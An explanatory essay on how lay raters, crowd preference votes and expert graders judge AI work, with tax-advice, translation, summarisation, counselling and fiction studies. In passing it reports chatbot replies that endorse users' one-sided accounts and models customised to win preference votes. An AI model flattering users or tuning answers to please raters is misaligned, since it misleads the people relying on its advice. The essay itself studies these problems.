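# Lay Approval and Expert Judgment: How Expert-Graded Tests Measure the Quality of AI Work

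## What lay raters and experts each judge

In an expert-graded test of AI, people who do a job for a living judge the quality of a system's work in that job. A tax adviser reads the tax memo, and a nurse reads the care plan. Each judges the deliverable, the finished product that a client or employer would receive. Much of what the public hears about the quality of AI systems comes instead from lay raters, who have no professional training in the field they are judging. They are far easier to find than experts and cost little or nothing. Lay raters often approve of work that a professional would send back, and this can happen even when they judge carefully.

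### A home sale with a date missing

One such case comes from Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), which tests AI agents (systems that work through a task in many steps, opening files and writing documents) on professional tax assignments. A client named Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and now wants to sell it. She asks whether it would be better for tax to close in October 2026 or January 2027. The agent correctly replied that on either date she would still meet the residence requirement for a tax break that excludes up to $250,000 of her gain. It didn't mention that she stops meeting the requirement around the end of August 2027.

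Under the rule, as the US tax authority (the IRS) summarizes it in *Topic no. 701, Sale of your home*, the seller must have owned the home and lived in it for at least 24 months of the five years ending on the day of sale. That five-year period moves forward with the sale date, but Anna's move-out date is fixed. The count below assumes that she lived in the condo without a break from before October 2021 until the end of August 2024.

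| Sale closes at the end of | Five years start at the end of | Months she lived there in those five years |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | October 2021 | 34 |
| January 2027 | January 2022 | 31 |
| August 2027 | August 2022 | 24 |
| October 2027 | October 2022 | 22 (too few) |

Anna can see that the reply answers her question, covers both dates and reads clearly. Every sentence in it is true. A tax professional sees that she has seven months of slack after January, and that buyers can back out and loans can fall through. Losing the whole exclusion would cost a seller who pays 15% on capital gains up to $37,500. The professional would probably also ask whether Anna had excluded the gain on another home in the previous two years, which would normally rule her out, and whether she was on extended duty in the military or the Foreign Service, which can suspend the five-year period. Anna mentions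 none of this in her question because she doesn't know the rule.

Surge AI ran the task five times on each of two models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra missed the deadline every time, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 found it every time. This is only one task, which Surge AI chose as an illustration. If Anna saw both replies side by side, she would at least notice that one mentioned an extra date. To know whether the date was right or whether it mattered, she would have to look up the rule or ask someone who knew it.

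### Qualities a buyer can check, and when

Economists sort the qualities of a product by when a buyer can check them. The colour of a jacket is a search quality, because the buyer can see it before paying. The taste of a restaurant meal is an experience quality, because the diner learns it by eating. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence qualities, which ordinary use never reveals. Their example was the removal of an appendix. The patient recovers either way, and only further, costly information would show whether the organ was diseased. A later economics paper, *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*, uses the example of a car repair. New brake shoes work just as well when the old ones had plenty of wear left, so the driver never finds out that the repair was unnecessary. A customer can also wrongly suspect bad work, since a tooth that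 starts to hurt doesn't prove that the dentist missed something at the last check-up.

Anyone can judge the length, layout and tone of an AI deliverable before using it. Users learn on first use whether a spreadsheet's formulas run or whether a recommended restaurant exists. But they may never learn whether a contract lacks a clause that a competent lawyer would have insisted on.

Whether the deadline missing from Anna's advice is a credence quality or an experience quality depends on when she sells. If she sells in January 2027, the deadline doesn't affect her and she thinks well of the advice for the rest of her life, so the flaw is a credence quality. If the sale slips to October 2027, she may learn about the rule from whoever prepares her tax return, too late to act on it, and the flaw is then a costly experience quality. Asking clients later whether they were satisfied would therefore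 catch bad advice only when chance had exposed the flaw.

Under Darby and Karni's definition, credence qualities are expensive to check but not impossible. Paying experts once to grade a sample of tasks can therefore give many users information that they could not each afford to buy.

### How preference votes become a ranking

The best-known measure of lay opinion about AI is the preference vote, in which a user picks the better of two answers with no stated criteria. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the website that made it popular. A visitor types any request, two anonymous models answer side by side, and the visitor picks one answer, calls it a tie, or marks both as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. The designers chose comparisons because asking thousands of strangers which answer they like more is easier than getting them to follow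 a consistent grading scheme.

To turn the votes into a ranking, the site uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Each AI model gets one score. If model A has score a and model B has score b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Equal scores give each model a 50% chance of winning, and a larger gap gives a more lopsided forecast. Suppose that A wins 60 of 100 votes against B, and B wins 70 of 100 against C. A's odds against B are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the score gap is the natural logarithm of that, about 0.41. B's odds against C are 70 to 30, or 2.33, for a gap of about 0.85. Only gaps matter, so C can have a score of 0, which puts B at 0.85 and A at 1.25. The formula then forecasts that A should beat C, a match nobody has voted on, with odds of 1.5 × 2.33 = 3.5, or about 78% of the time. With many models and votes that aren't perfectly consistent, a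 computer searches for the scores that make the actual votes most probable.

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) explains that Arena gives a tie half the weight of a decisive vote, then rescales and shifts the scores so that one reference model scores 1,114. The paper also warns that the margins at the top can be thin enough for a handful of votes to change the rankings. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the method also requires that the votes come from an unbiased sample of match-ups and that a chain of opponents connect every model to every other.

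Giving each model a single score is a strong simplification. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested it on 1.8 million Arena votes in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* and found it less accurate for closely related models. Meta's Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, while their results against shared opponents imply 60.3%. The likely reason is that near-copies differ in only a few details, so voters compare them on those details alone. Direct votes are therefore a better measure of how far a lab's new version beats its old one. Correcting for the effect barely changed the order of the leaderboard, so the method still ranks models by voter preference fairly well.

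The problem for someone in Anna's position is that the formula records each vote only as a win, a loss or a tie, without the voter's reason. The vote of a tax attorney who spotted the missing deadline counts as much as the vote of a visitor who liked the headings.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Reliability is how consistently graders judge the same work, and validity is whether their judgments measure the quality they are said to measure.

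Suppose ten home sellers each read two replies to Anna's question. One reply sets out the two dates in a tidy table but omits the deadline, and the other is a plain paragraph that includes it. All ten choose the table, and so do all ten sellers in a second group, so the result is perfectly reliable. The votes are a valid measure of which reply home sellers like, but all twenty are wrong about which reply is safer to act on. Recruiting a thousand more sellers would only make that wrong answer look more certain. Validity is a property of a claim about what a score means, so the same votes can be good evidence for one claim and useless for another.

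Low reliability does damage of its own. If graders contradict one another at random, their verdicts can't track anything.

To test their voters, Chiang and colleagues had Berkeley graduate students judge a sample of the same Arena battles blind, spending three to five minutes on each and checking facts with a search engine. The voters agreed with the graduate students on 73% to 83% of battles, and the students agreed with each other on 79% and 90% in the two match-ups they judged. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the gap to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors, and concluded that the votes were of decent quality.

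That conclusion is a little generous. In one match-up, users preferred GPT-4-Turbo to the much weaker Llama-2-13B in 81.2% of battles, and the first judge did so in 89.4%. Two people choosing at random, but favouring GPT-4-Turbo at those rates, would agree about 75% of the time, ties aside, while the users and that judge agreed 72.8% of the time. The other pairings agreed more often than chance would predict, and the best of them reached 83.1% against roughly 71% expected by chance. The judges were also graduate students with a search engine, not practitioners in each question's field, so the study provides little evidence about flaws that only a practitioner would notice.

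### From exams to votes to graded work

Exam questions were the standard way to compare language models before crowd votes, and both have been used since. An exam-style test has fixed questions with known answers, often multiple choice, so it is easy to run and repeat. Chiang and colleagues wanted an alternative because the questions are closed, unlike most real requests, because test items leak into training data over time, and because nobody can write down a single right answer for many complex tasks. Exams also become less useful over time. The testing company Vals AI has retired its *TaxEval*, a set of tax questions, because scores no longer separated the models. The top score was 80.38% in September 2026.

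Crowd votes, which Chatbot Arena began collecting in April 2023, fixed many of these problems because the questions were fresh and open-ended and needed no answer key. But the designers said the voters were probably mostly hobbyists and researchers, and their requests may not resemble specialised professional work. Companies also gained a reason to game the ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reported that some companies tested several private variants and could withdraw the scores they disliked; one company tested 27. Picking the best of many noisy scores inflates the result even when the variants are equally good. If each score has a typical error of 10 points, the best score among 27 identical variants will be about 20 points too high.

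Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that it had customised to win human preference. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Arena's operators said that Meta should have made this clearer. They tightened their policies, and in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* they thanked the critics and said they planned improvements. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* for October 2026 shows new models joining separate rankings for agents and web development.

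The harshest criticism comes from Surge AI, which sells expert grading and so has a commercial interest in the question. It argues that Arena records which answer a person likes two seconds after reading it, when it would be more useful to know which answer they would still be glad of a month later, and that voters reward padding and formatting. Surge AI reports that its staff reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them, which is about the rate expected by chance and far more disagreement than Chiang and colleagues found. Some of the difference may arise because later models are harder to tell apart than GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 were, and some because Surge AI chose both the votes and the judges.

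Expert-graded tests address the complaint that neither exams nor votes resemble a job. In *GDPval*, OpenAI researchers Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals compare AI deliverables blind with a human professional's, spending more than an hour per comparison. The task instructions supplied all the context. In Surge AI's tax test, the instructions are deliberately incomplete, as Anna's were. Tax experts write the assignments and the criteria, and an attempt passes only if it meets at least 95% of the criteria. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passes 10.8% of the time.

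Much of the gap between 10.8% on this test and 80% on Vals AI's tax questions could come from the scoring rule. If a deliverable had 20 criteria and a model met each one 80% of the time, independently of the rest, it would meet 19 or more, and so pass, on only about 7% of attempts. The ranking is also imprecise. All but one of the scores for this test on Surge AI's *Benchmarks* page are multiples of 0.4%, which would fit five attempts at each of 50 tasks. If so, the leader passed four more attempts out of 250 than Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 9.2%.

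Experts who grade against a list of criteria catch only the omissions that the list's writers foresaw. A missing deadline that none of the writers thought of would go unnoticed, as it did with Anna. Readers of the published score cannot easily tell how good those writers were. Surge AI describes a few of them in a line or two each, including a tax attorney with more than ten years' experience and a director at the accounting firm Baker Tilly. Unless the publisher discloses how it chose its experts and how often they agreed, their competence is itself close to a credence quality.

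## Studies in which both groups rated the same work

To measure the gap between lay raters and experts directly, researchers need both groups to judge the same work. Ideally, the groups also answer the same questions, use the same scale and get the same amount of help, but few studies meet all these conditions. In some, only the experts had a second look at their scores. In others, the two groups answered different questions, so a difference between them may have little to do with expertise. The studies also report results in different units, such as correlations, rankings and shares of errors caught, so we can't compare the size of the gap in translation with the gap in therapy.

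### Two panels and 1,600 news summaries

The most detailed comparison uses short news summaries. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) collected 16 automatic systems' summaries of each of 100 CNN and Daily Mail articles, 1,600 in all. Three experts and five crowdworkers scored every summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria. Coherence is how well the sentences build on one another, and fluency is how well formed each sentence is. Consistency is whether the summary sticks to the facts in the article, which the raters could read. Relevance is whether the summary keeps the article's important points.

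Two of the experts had written conference papers on summarisation, and the third had written an undergraduate thesis on it. They knew how summarisation systems go wrong, but they weren't journalists or editors and didn't write summaries for a living. The crowdworkers came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace, had long records of approved work and earned about $12 an hour.

When Fabbri and colleagues averaged each panel's scores, the correlation between the two panels was close to 0, meaning that a high score from one did little to predict a high score from the other. Their examples include three summaries of a story about a royal guard who lost his footing outside Buckingham Palace.

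| Summary | Criterion | Experts' average | Crowdworkers' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well written and complete | All four | 5.0 | 3.4 to 3.8 |
| Unclear pronouns, factual slips | Consistency | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Accurate, but stutters ("camera camera camera") | Fluency | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| The same stuttering summary | Consistency | 5.0 | 3.2 |

In these examples, the crowdworkers' scores were almost all near 3. They rated the good summary well below the experts' score and rated the flawed summaries higher than the experts did on the criterion where the flaw lay, so they weren't simply more lenient.

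Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, reexamined the same scores one criterion at a time. The correlation between the two panels ranged from 0.006 for consistency to 0.072 for relevance. One crowdworker's scores correlated at 0.61 to 0.63 with the average of the other four, so random clicking by the crowdworkers doesn't explain the low correlation between the panels.

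For coherence, Narayanan puts the reliability of the experts' average at 0.79 and that of the crowd's at 0.83, where 1 would mean that a new panel of the same kind gives the same averages. If two panels that reliable were measuring the same quality, their scores should correlate at about √(0.79 × 0.83), or 0.81, but the actual correlation was 0.04.

### Whether the scores can tell systems apart

A test of AI systems exists to show which system does better work, so Narayanan asked how much each panel's scores depended on which system had written the summary. The measure for this is eta-squared (η²), the share of all the variation in the scores that the group averages account for:

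η² = Σ n × (group average − overall average)² / Σ (score − overall average)²

Here n is the number of scores in a group, the top sum runs over the groups, and the bottom sum runs over every score. Suppose two systems each summarise two articles, and two panels score the summaries.

| | Panel 1, article 1 | Panel 1, article 2 | Panel 2, article 1 | Panel 2, article 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
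| System B | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Both panels give the same four scores, with an overall average of 3 and a bottom sum of 4 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 10. In panel 1, system A averages 4.5 and system B 1.5. Each is 1.5 away from 3, so the top sum is 2 × 2.25 + 2 × 2.25 = 9, and η² by system is 0.9. In panel 2, the systems average 3.5 and 2.5, so the top sum is 1 and η² is 0.1. If the scores are grouped by article instead, η² is 0.1 for panel 1 and 0.9 for panel 2. Panel 2's scores vary as much as panel 1's, but mostly between articles rather than between systems.

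The crowdworkers behaved rather like panel 2. The table gives Narayanan's figures.

| Criterion | Experts, η² by system | Crowd, η² by system | Experts, η² by article | Crowd, η² by article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.300 | 0.006 | 0.144 | 0.128 |
| Consistency | 0.339 | 0.010 | 0.054 | 0.155 |
| Fluency | 0.242 | 0.012 | 0.089 | 0.109 |
| Relevance | 0.179 | 0.012 | 0.232 | 0.152 |
| Expected by chance | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.062 | 0.062 |

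Even random scores give an η² above 0, because the 16 systems' averages are almost never exactly equal. With 1,600 scores, chance alone produces an η² of about 15/1,599 for systems and 99/1,599 for articles, as shown in the last row. The crowd's η² for systems is at chance level on every criterion. A leaderboard built from the crowd's scores would rank the 16 systems in close to random order, even though the crowdworkers agreed with one another quite well.

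The consistency row is the most informative. Whether a summary is true to its article shouldn't depend on what the story is about. The experts' scores depend on the article no more than chance would produce, but the crowd's depend on it a lot. Perhaps the crowd found some stories more believable than others.

The articles account for at most 16% of the variation, so most of the crowd's agreement is still unexplained. Summary length doesn't explain it either, because crowd scores hardly correlate with length. A clerical error that matched the crowd's scores to the wrong summaries of the right articles would produce much the same pattern. Neither paper reports such an error, but Narayanan's checks on the data, which reproduced the published agreement within each panel, wouldn't have caught it. This data set alone is not a sound basis for a general claim about lay raters.

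Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, found what looks like even worse agreement, with a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.39 between the crowd's fluency scores and the experts'. On this measure, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Unlike a correlation, it also penalises a difference in overall level. The experts gave nearly every system an average above 4.4 for fluency, so a crowd that scored around the middle of the scale would disagree with them almost everywhere. The negative alpha probably reflects that difference in level more than any reversed idea of good grammar.

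Narayanan also had AI graders score the summaries, using one family of language models in six sizes. The smallest model had an average correlation of 0.13 with the experts, and the largest, 64 times its size, reached 0.55. The largest model's correlation with the crowd was only 0.04, no better than the smallest's. A developer advertising how well the largest model "agrees with humans" could truthfully report either 0.55 or 0.04, depending on whether the comparison was with the experts or the crowd.

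The two panels also worked under different rules. The experts scored in two rounds. In the second, they could see their colleagues' first scores and rechecked any score that differed from a colleague's by more than 2 points. The crowdworkers had one round and saw nobody else's scores. In the first round the experts agreed with one another less than the crowdworkers did, with an alpha of 0.41 against 0.49. The experts' alpha rose to 0.71 in the second round, so much of their consistency comes from the procedure. The recheck alone seems unlikely to have erased a real correlation with the crowd, since it dealt only with large disagreements. Still, Narayanan draws no conclusion about the skill of either group, and that seems right. Of 13 data sets that Narayanan examined, only *SummEval* allowed this comparison item by item.

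### Professional translators and crowdworkers

Translation allows a tighter comparison, although the systems date from 2020 and the results are now history. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, gave the same translations to crowdworkers and to professional translators, and both groups used the same scale from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). For English to German there were 1,418 passages, most of them a sentence long, in ten versions each. Three versions came from human translators and seven from machines. These are some of the average scores:

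| Translation into German | Crowdworkers | Professional translators |
|---|---|---|
| Human B | 5.31 | 5.16 |
| Human A | 5.20 | 4.90 |
| Human P (a deliberately free paraphrase) | 5.04 | 4.32 |
| Best machine system | 5.11 | 3.95 |
| Weakest machine system | 4.85 | 3.32 |

Here lay raters approved of work that professionals marked down. The two groups' scores differed by 0.15 points for the best human translation and by 1.16 points for the best machine translation. The crowdworkers' scores for all ten versions spanned no more than half a point, while the professionals' spanned almost two. Crowdworkers ranked the free paraphrase below two of the seven machine translations, but professionals ranked it above all of them. Freitag and colleagues think that crowdworkers favour literal translations because those are easier to check.

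For Chinese-to-English translation, the crowd ranked a machine system first and one of the two human translators seventh out of ten. The professionals ranked both human translators highest.

Each passage got three professional ratings but only one crowd rating. Averaging more ratings makes a ranking steadier, so some of the disorder in the crowd's ranking may be noise. But averaging doesn't lower scores, so it can't explain why professionals scored the machines more than a point lower. Unlike *SummEval*, this study also checked the professionals' ranking with a second method. A separate group of six professionals marked every error in the same translations, with 5 penalty points for most major errors and 1 for most minor ones. Neither group saw the other's work, yet their rankings of the systems largely matched.

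### Emotional support and advice on abuse

For a translation there is a source text to check against. Personal advice has no such text, and the evidence on it is messier.

A warm reply to someone in distress may also confirm a one-sided account of a quarrel. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) examined whether ordinary readers notice this. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 answer Reddit posts in three ways: without special instructions, as a close friend, and as a licensed therapist. Two raters from a university counselling programme looked for nine behaviours in 60 of the replies. Ninety-four lay raters looked for the same behaviours, with about three people rating each reply.

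The researchers call three of the behaviours endorsement: agreeing with the user about what caused the trouble, agreeing with the user's moral judgment of someone else, and intensifying the emotion. Both trained raters saw one of these in 30 cases. The majority of lay raters caught it in 18 of those cases, or 60%, though with so few cases the true rate could be between 42% and 75%. For soothing behaviours, the lay majority caught 86%. Lay raters also found the three kinds of reply about equally helpful, at 2.73, 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4, although AI graders that checked almost 9,000 replies found more endorsement in the friend's replies than in the therapist's.

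These lay raters had instructions to look for endorsement and still missed two cases in five, so a user who isn't looking would presumably miss more. But the trained raters never scored helpfulness, and endorsement is sometimes the right response, for instance when somebody really has been treated badly. The study therefore shows that lay raters overlook something, which is less than showing that they approve of replies a counsellor would reject. The two trained raters were also far from unanimous about endorsement. Their agreement was 0.40 on the kappa scale, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and the lay raters' average agreed with the trained raters' average about equally well, at 0.41. (Averages are steadier than one person's scores, which flatters the second figure.)

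Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, studied a field where bad advice is dangerous. Their subject is people whose partners spy on them or harass them through phones, shared accounts or hidden trackers. Four chatbots answered questions from such people: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7, and two services built for abuse survivors, called Ruth and Aimee. Two researchers, on a team that includes people who work directly with survivors, checked 268 answers against trusted sources. They rated 86% as less than fully accurate, complete and safe. (The introduction to the paper gives 81%.)

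That standard is strict, since an answer could fall short by leaving out one relevant warning. Other faults were plain errors, such as the 21 cases in which a chatbot recommended a VPN, which hides a user's internet address, against spyware, account hijacking or harassment. A VPN stops none of these. The answers also often suggested changes to a phone or account without warning that an abuser who notices may become more violent.

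The lay raters were 114 survivors, who each rated five answers. Most felt at least somewhat confident that they could follow the advice. They gave Aimee's answers the highest average rating for confidence and the lowest for difficulty, but the experts judged 74% of Aimee's answers unsafe, the worst result of the four chatbots. Across all the chatbots, survivors rated the answers that the experts considered perfect no better than the others, though the experts considered only 22 answers perfect, too few to reveal a modest difference.

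The survivors judged whether they could act on an answer, which the experts had deliberately left to them. Nobody asked them whether the answer was correct, so their ratings don't show that they trusted dangerous advice. Survivors' comments mentioned fear of retaliation 72 times, a danger the experts found the answers had left out. These lay raters knew things about living with an abuser that matter a great deal for the quality of advice, but they were less likely to know whether a VPN removes spyware.

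### Readers who liked a summary and understood it less

Another way to test lay approval is to check whether the work served its purpose for the reader. Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, did this with summaries of medical research for the general public. They took 50 research abstracts with human-written summaries and had a language model write six more summaries of each. Then 150 crowdworkers without medical training rated the summaries and answered multiple-choice questions about the content. The questions were the same whichever version a reader had seen.

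Readers rated the human and AI versions about equally simple, coherent and faithful to the research. The only significant difference in the ratings was that one set of AI summaries, written to be as informative as possible, scored lower for useful background. But readers of the human versions answered significantly more questions correctly, although standard readability formulas scored the AI versions as easier to read.

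No experts took part, so this study doesn't compare two groups of raters. It is still relevant because a comprehension test doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of quality, and it isn't open to the objection that translators and counsellors merely have fussier tastes than the public. Readers tended to give higher ratings to the summaries they understood better, but the link was too weak to identify from the ratings which kind of summary worked best. Readers also did about equally well with both kinds when they had to recall the content in their own words.

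### Small, absent and reversed gaps

Lay raters sometimes do about as well as experts. Reiter (2023), in *Are Experts Needed in Human Evaluation?*, recalls a 2009 evaluation in which his team had both groups judge weather forecasts and saw no large difference between them. He gives no numbers, so the evidence is weak, but the result is plausible because most people have read thousands of forecasts and know what they want from one.

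The same article describes an experiment in which therapists and lay people judged short counselling replies that reflect a client's words back. The two groups' judgments correlated at 0.74 for replies by GPT-2, an early language model, and at 0.44 for replies by its successor, GPT-3. Reiter concludes that lay raters become less useful as the text gets better, because the remaining faults are subtler. That may well be true, but a correlation also tends to fall when the items become more alike. If most of GPT-3's replies were decent, there were fewer obvious failures for both groups to agree on, and lay raters could have been just as perceptive as before. Both groups also gave the same replies by real therapists lower marks when they appeared among GPT-3's replies instead of GPT-2's, and the effect was stronger in the lay group.

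*Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2025) compared AI and therapist answers to 90 questions from a public website where licensed therapists reply to strangers. Each question was paired with one therapist's answer and one from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. Ratings came from 150 ordinary users and 23 licensed therapists, who were not told that some answers came from AI. Both groups preferred the AI answers for clarity, support, respect and overall liking, and the therapists also rated them more acceptable from a professional perspective.

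The users' result is very strong statistically, while the therapists' is weaker, as one would expect from 23 people. All 18 of the therapists' comparisons (six qualities for each of three models) favoured the AI, but only three pass the strict threshold that Wang and colleagues mention for this many tests. The human answers were short posts on a message board, which may not be therapists' best work, and the AI answers were much longer. The researchers had also checked every answer beforehand for harmful content, which removes the failures a therapist would be most likely to catch. Despite these ratings, about three quarters of the users would rather take such questions to a human therapist, and 70% of the therapists were extremely unlikely to recommend AI for the sort of advice given in a therapy session.

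In fiction, the gap between trained writers' and general readers' judgments was large for one kind of AI passage and much smaller for another. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had AI models and writers from leading US creative-writing programmes write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors. In blind comparisons, 28 trained writers and 516 college-educated general readers chose the better passage of each pair, once for style and once for quality. For the first kind of AI passage, the models got the same instructions as the writers. For the second, the researchers fine-tuned a model (trained it further) on the complete works of one author.

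The results are odds ratios. Below 1 the readers favoured the human passage, and above 1 the AI's.

| | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions, style | 0.16 | 1.06 |
| Ordinary instructions, quality | 0.13 | 1.82 |
| Fine-tuned on the author, style | 8.16 | 16.65 |
| Fine-tuned on the author, quality | 1.87 | 5.42 |

These odds ratios make the preferences look stronger than they were. Each ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. Readers had to pick one of the two, so the second odds are the reciprocal of the first, and the ratio is the square of the odds of choosing the AI passage. An odds ratio of 1.87 therefore means odds of about 1.37 to 1, or a 58% win rate for the AI. For general readers, the ratio of 5.42 means a 70% win rate.

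When the AI was given ordinary instructions, the trained writers strongly preferred the human passages, while the general readers leaned towards the AI ones. After the AI was fine-tuned, the trained writers also preferred its passages, though by a narrower margin. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a companion paper with the same design, reports that the trained writers chose human work in 82.7% of comparisons before fine-tuning and AI work in 62% after it.

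The trained writers had written the human passages. They judged their peers' work but never their own, and any loyalty this created did not stop them from choosing the AI passages after fine-tuning. The general readers hardly agreed with one another about quality, with a kappa of 0.08 against 0.41 for the trained writers before fine-tuning, so their average doesn't show how widely their tastes varied. The 450-word passages were also too short to test whether a writer can hold a plot together. Even so, someone who had run only the first half of the experiment, before fine-tuning, would have concluded that experts reject AI fiction and the public doesn't. That was true only of the models without fine-tuning, and Chakrabarty and colleagues put the median cost of fine-tuning and generation at $81 per author.

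### Where the gap is large and where it is small

Translation has the best evidence for a large gap. Both groups used the same scale, the professionals marked the machine translations down far more than the crowd did, and a second group of professionals agreed with the first. The gap is probably large for technical safety advice too, given how many faults the experts found in answers that survivors felt able to follow, but nobody has yet asked both groups the same question. In both fields, graders need knowledge that the text itself doesn't provide.

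The gap between lay and expert ratings seems small for weather forecasts, and for mental-health answers when the questions are about clarity, warmth and respect, which any reader can judge. It grows when graders have to spot a particular behaviour, such as endorsement, even in emotional support, so the profession involved is a poor guide to the size of the gap. News summaries don't fit either pattern. The crowdworkers had the article in front of them and needed no special training to check the summaries against it, but their scores had almost nothing in common with the experts'.

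None of these studies had physicians and patients rate the same medical answers, or tax advisers and their clients rate the same memo. The size of the gap between expert and lay ratings is therefore a guess for most of the work in today's expert-graded tests. The fiction results suggest that even a measured gap may no longer hold once the model changes. To measure the gap in a particular field, a test designer would have to give lay raters a sample of the graded work, with the same questions and procedure the experts had.

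## Why lay approval departs from expert judgment

A lay rater may approve of flawed work because they did not check it, or because they judged it by its length and tone, its agreement with their own views, or the system's reputation. Researchers have a lot of data on length and tone and some good experiments on agreement and reputation. They have little direct data on how often people check an answer, although unchecked errors probably do the most damage in professional work.

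### The cost of checking

Checking an answer is worthwhile when the chance of finding an error, multiplied by the loss it would cause, exceeds the value of the time spent checking. A visitor to Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) loses nothing by voting for a wrong answer, so even ten minutes of checking isn't worthwhile. For Anna, the home seller from the tax example, a 2% chance of losing $37,500 would justify spending up to $750 worth of time on checking. But she would make this calculation only if she suspected that the reply was missing something.

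Omissions are harder for a careful reader to catch than false statements, which the reader can look up. To find an omission, the reader has to work out what a complete answer would contain and compare the reply with it, which is most of what an expert does. A search engine doesn't help much until the reader knows what to search for.

The evidence fits this account but doesn't prove it. In one example from Surge AI's review of Arena votes, the winning answer to a question about *The Wizard of Oz* made up something that Dorothy says. Any voter could have checked that, but Surge AI chose the example, so it may not be typical. The lay raters who overlooked endorsement in replies to Reddit posts knew what to look for, so inattention can't be the whole explanation. Neither Surge AI nor the endorsement study varied how much time or incentive raters had to check answers. An experiment could give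 some lay raters more time and pay them for each error they found. If they then caught most of what the experts caught, the problem would be a lack of effort rather than a lack of knowledge.

### Length, formatting and tone

Readers who can't easily judge an answer's substance may judge it by its appearance. In August 2024, LMSYS, the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, tried to measure how much appearance affected votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) begins by noting that the small model GPT-4o mini ranked surprisingly high on the leaderboard, while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than people's experience with them suggested.

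LMSYS added style to the formula that turns votes into scores. With length alone, the new version looks like this:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a − g × z))

As before, a and b are the two models' scores. The term z measures how much longer A's answer is than B's, and g is a coefficient that LMSYS estimates from the votes together with the scores. LMSYS calculates z by dividing the difference in length by the combined length. An answer of 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) against one of 20 gives 0.33, while 520 against 500 gives only 0.02. Finally, LMSYS puts all the style measures on a common scale so that their coefficients are comparable.

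The statistical fit can separate the effect of length from ability because a model writes long answers in some battles and short ones in others. If model A beats model B mainly when A's answer is longer, the fit attributes those wins to length and lowers A's score.

Length mattered most, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If the common scale is in standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win about 56% of the time when the two models were otherwise equal. That advantage equals about 43 points on Arena's scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1.

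The table gives some of the changes in rank. Models can share a rank when their scores are too close to separate.

| Model | Original rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

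The leader stayed in first place, but two small models with an appealing style fell a long way. Controlling for formatting moved Claude 3 Opus more than controlling for length did, even though the formatting coefficients were small. They were small partly because long answers tend to contain more lists. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111.

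Tone also affects which answers users prefer. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* counted emojis and used a language model to sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, by 54% to 46%, which Arena attributes to some users asking a chatbot to insult them and being pleased when it does. When Arena also adjusted its rankings for tone and emojis, Grok-3 and the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped, and the drier Claude 3.7 rose.

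The best-known result on confidence comes from *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2024), in which Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo varied how assertively language models wrote. Raters noticed fewer factual errors in the assertive answers than those answers contained. This is stronger evidence of misjudgment than a preference for long answers, because the raters were asked about facts.

LMSYS acknowledged that style adjustment can take away credit a model earned, since an answer may be longer because it explains its reasoning. The adjustment can also leave bias in the rankings if the regression omits a feature that voters respond to, as it did with tone at first. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a French government-backed arena, points out that the LMSYS analysis couldn't determine whether style was a bias or a sign of quality. In August 2025 Arena noticed that style had different effects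 on its web search leaderboard, and ranked those models without the adjustment while it investigated.

The adjustment does little for someone in Anna's position. It would remove the advantage that a tidy table gives the reply that omits the deadline, but it can't add credit for the deadline, because the voters never gave any.

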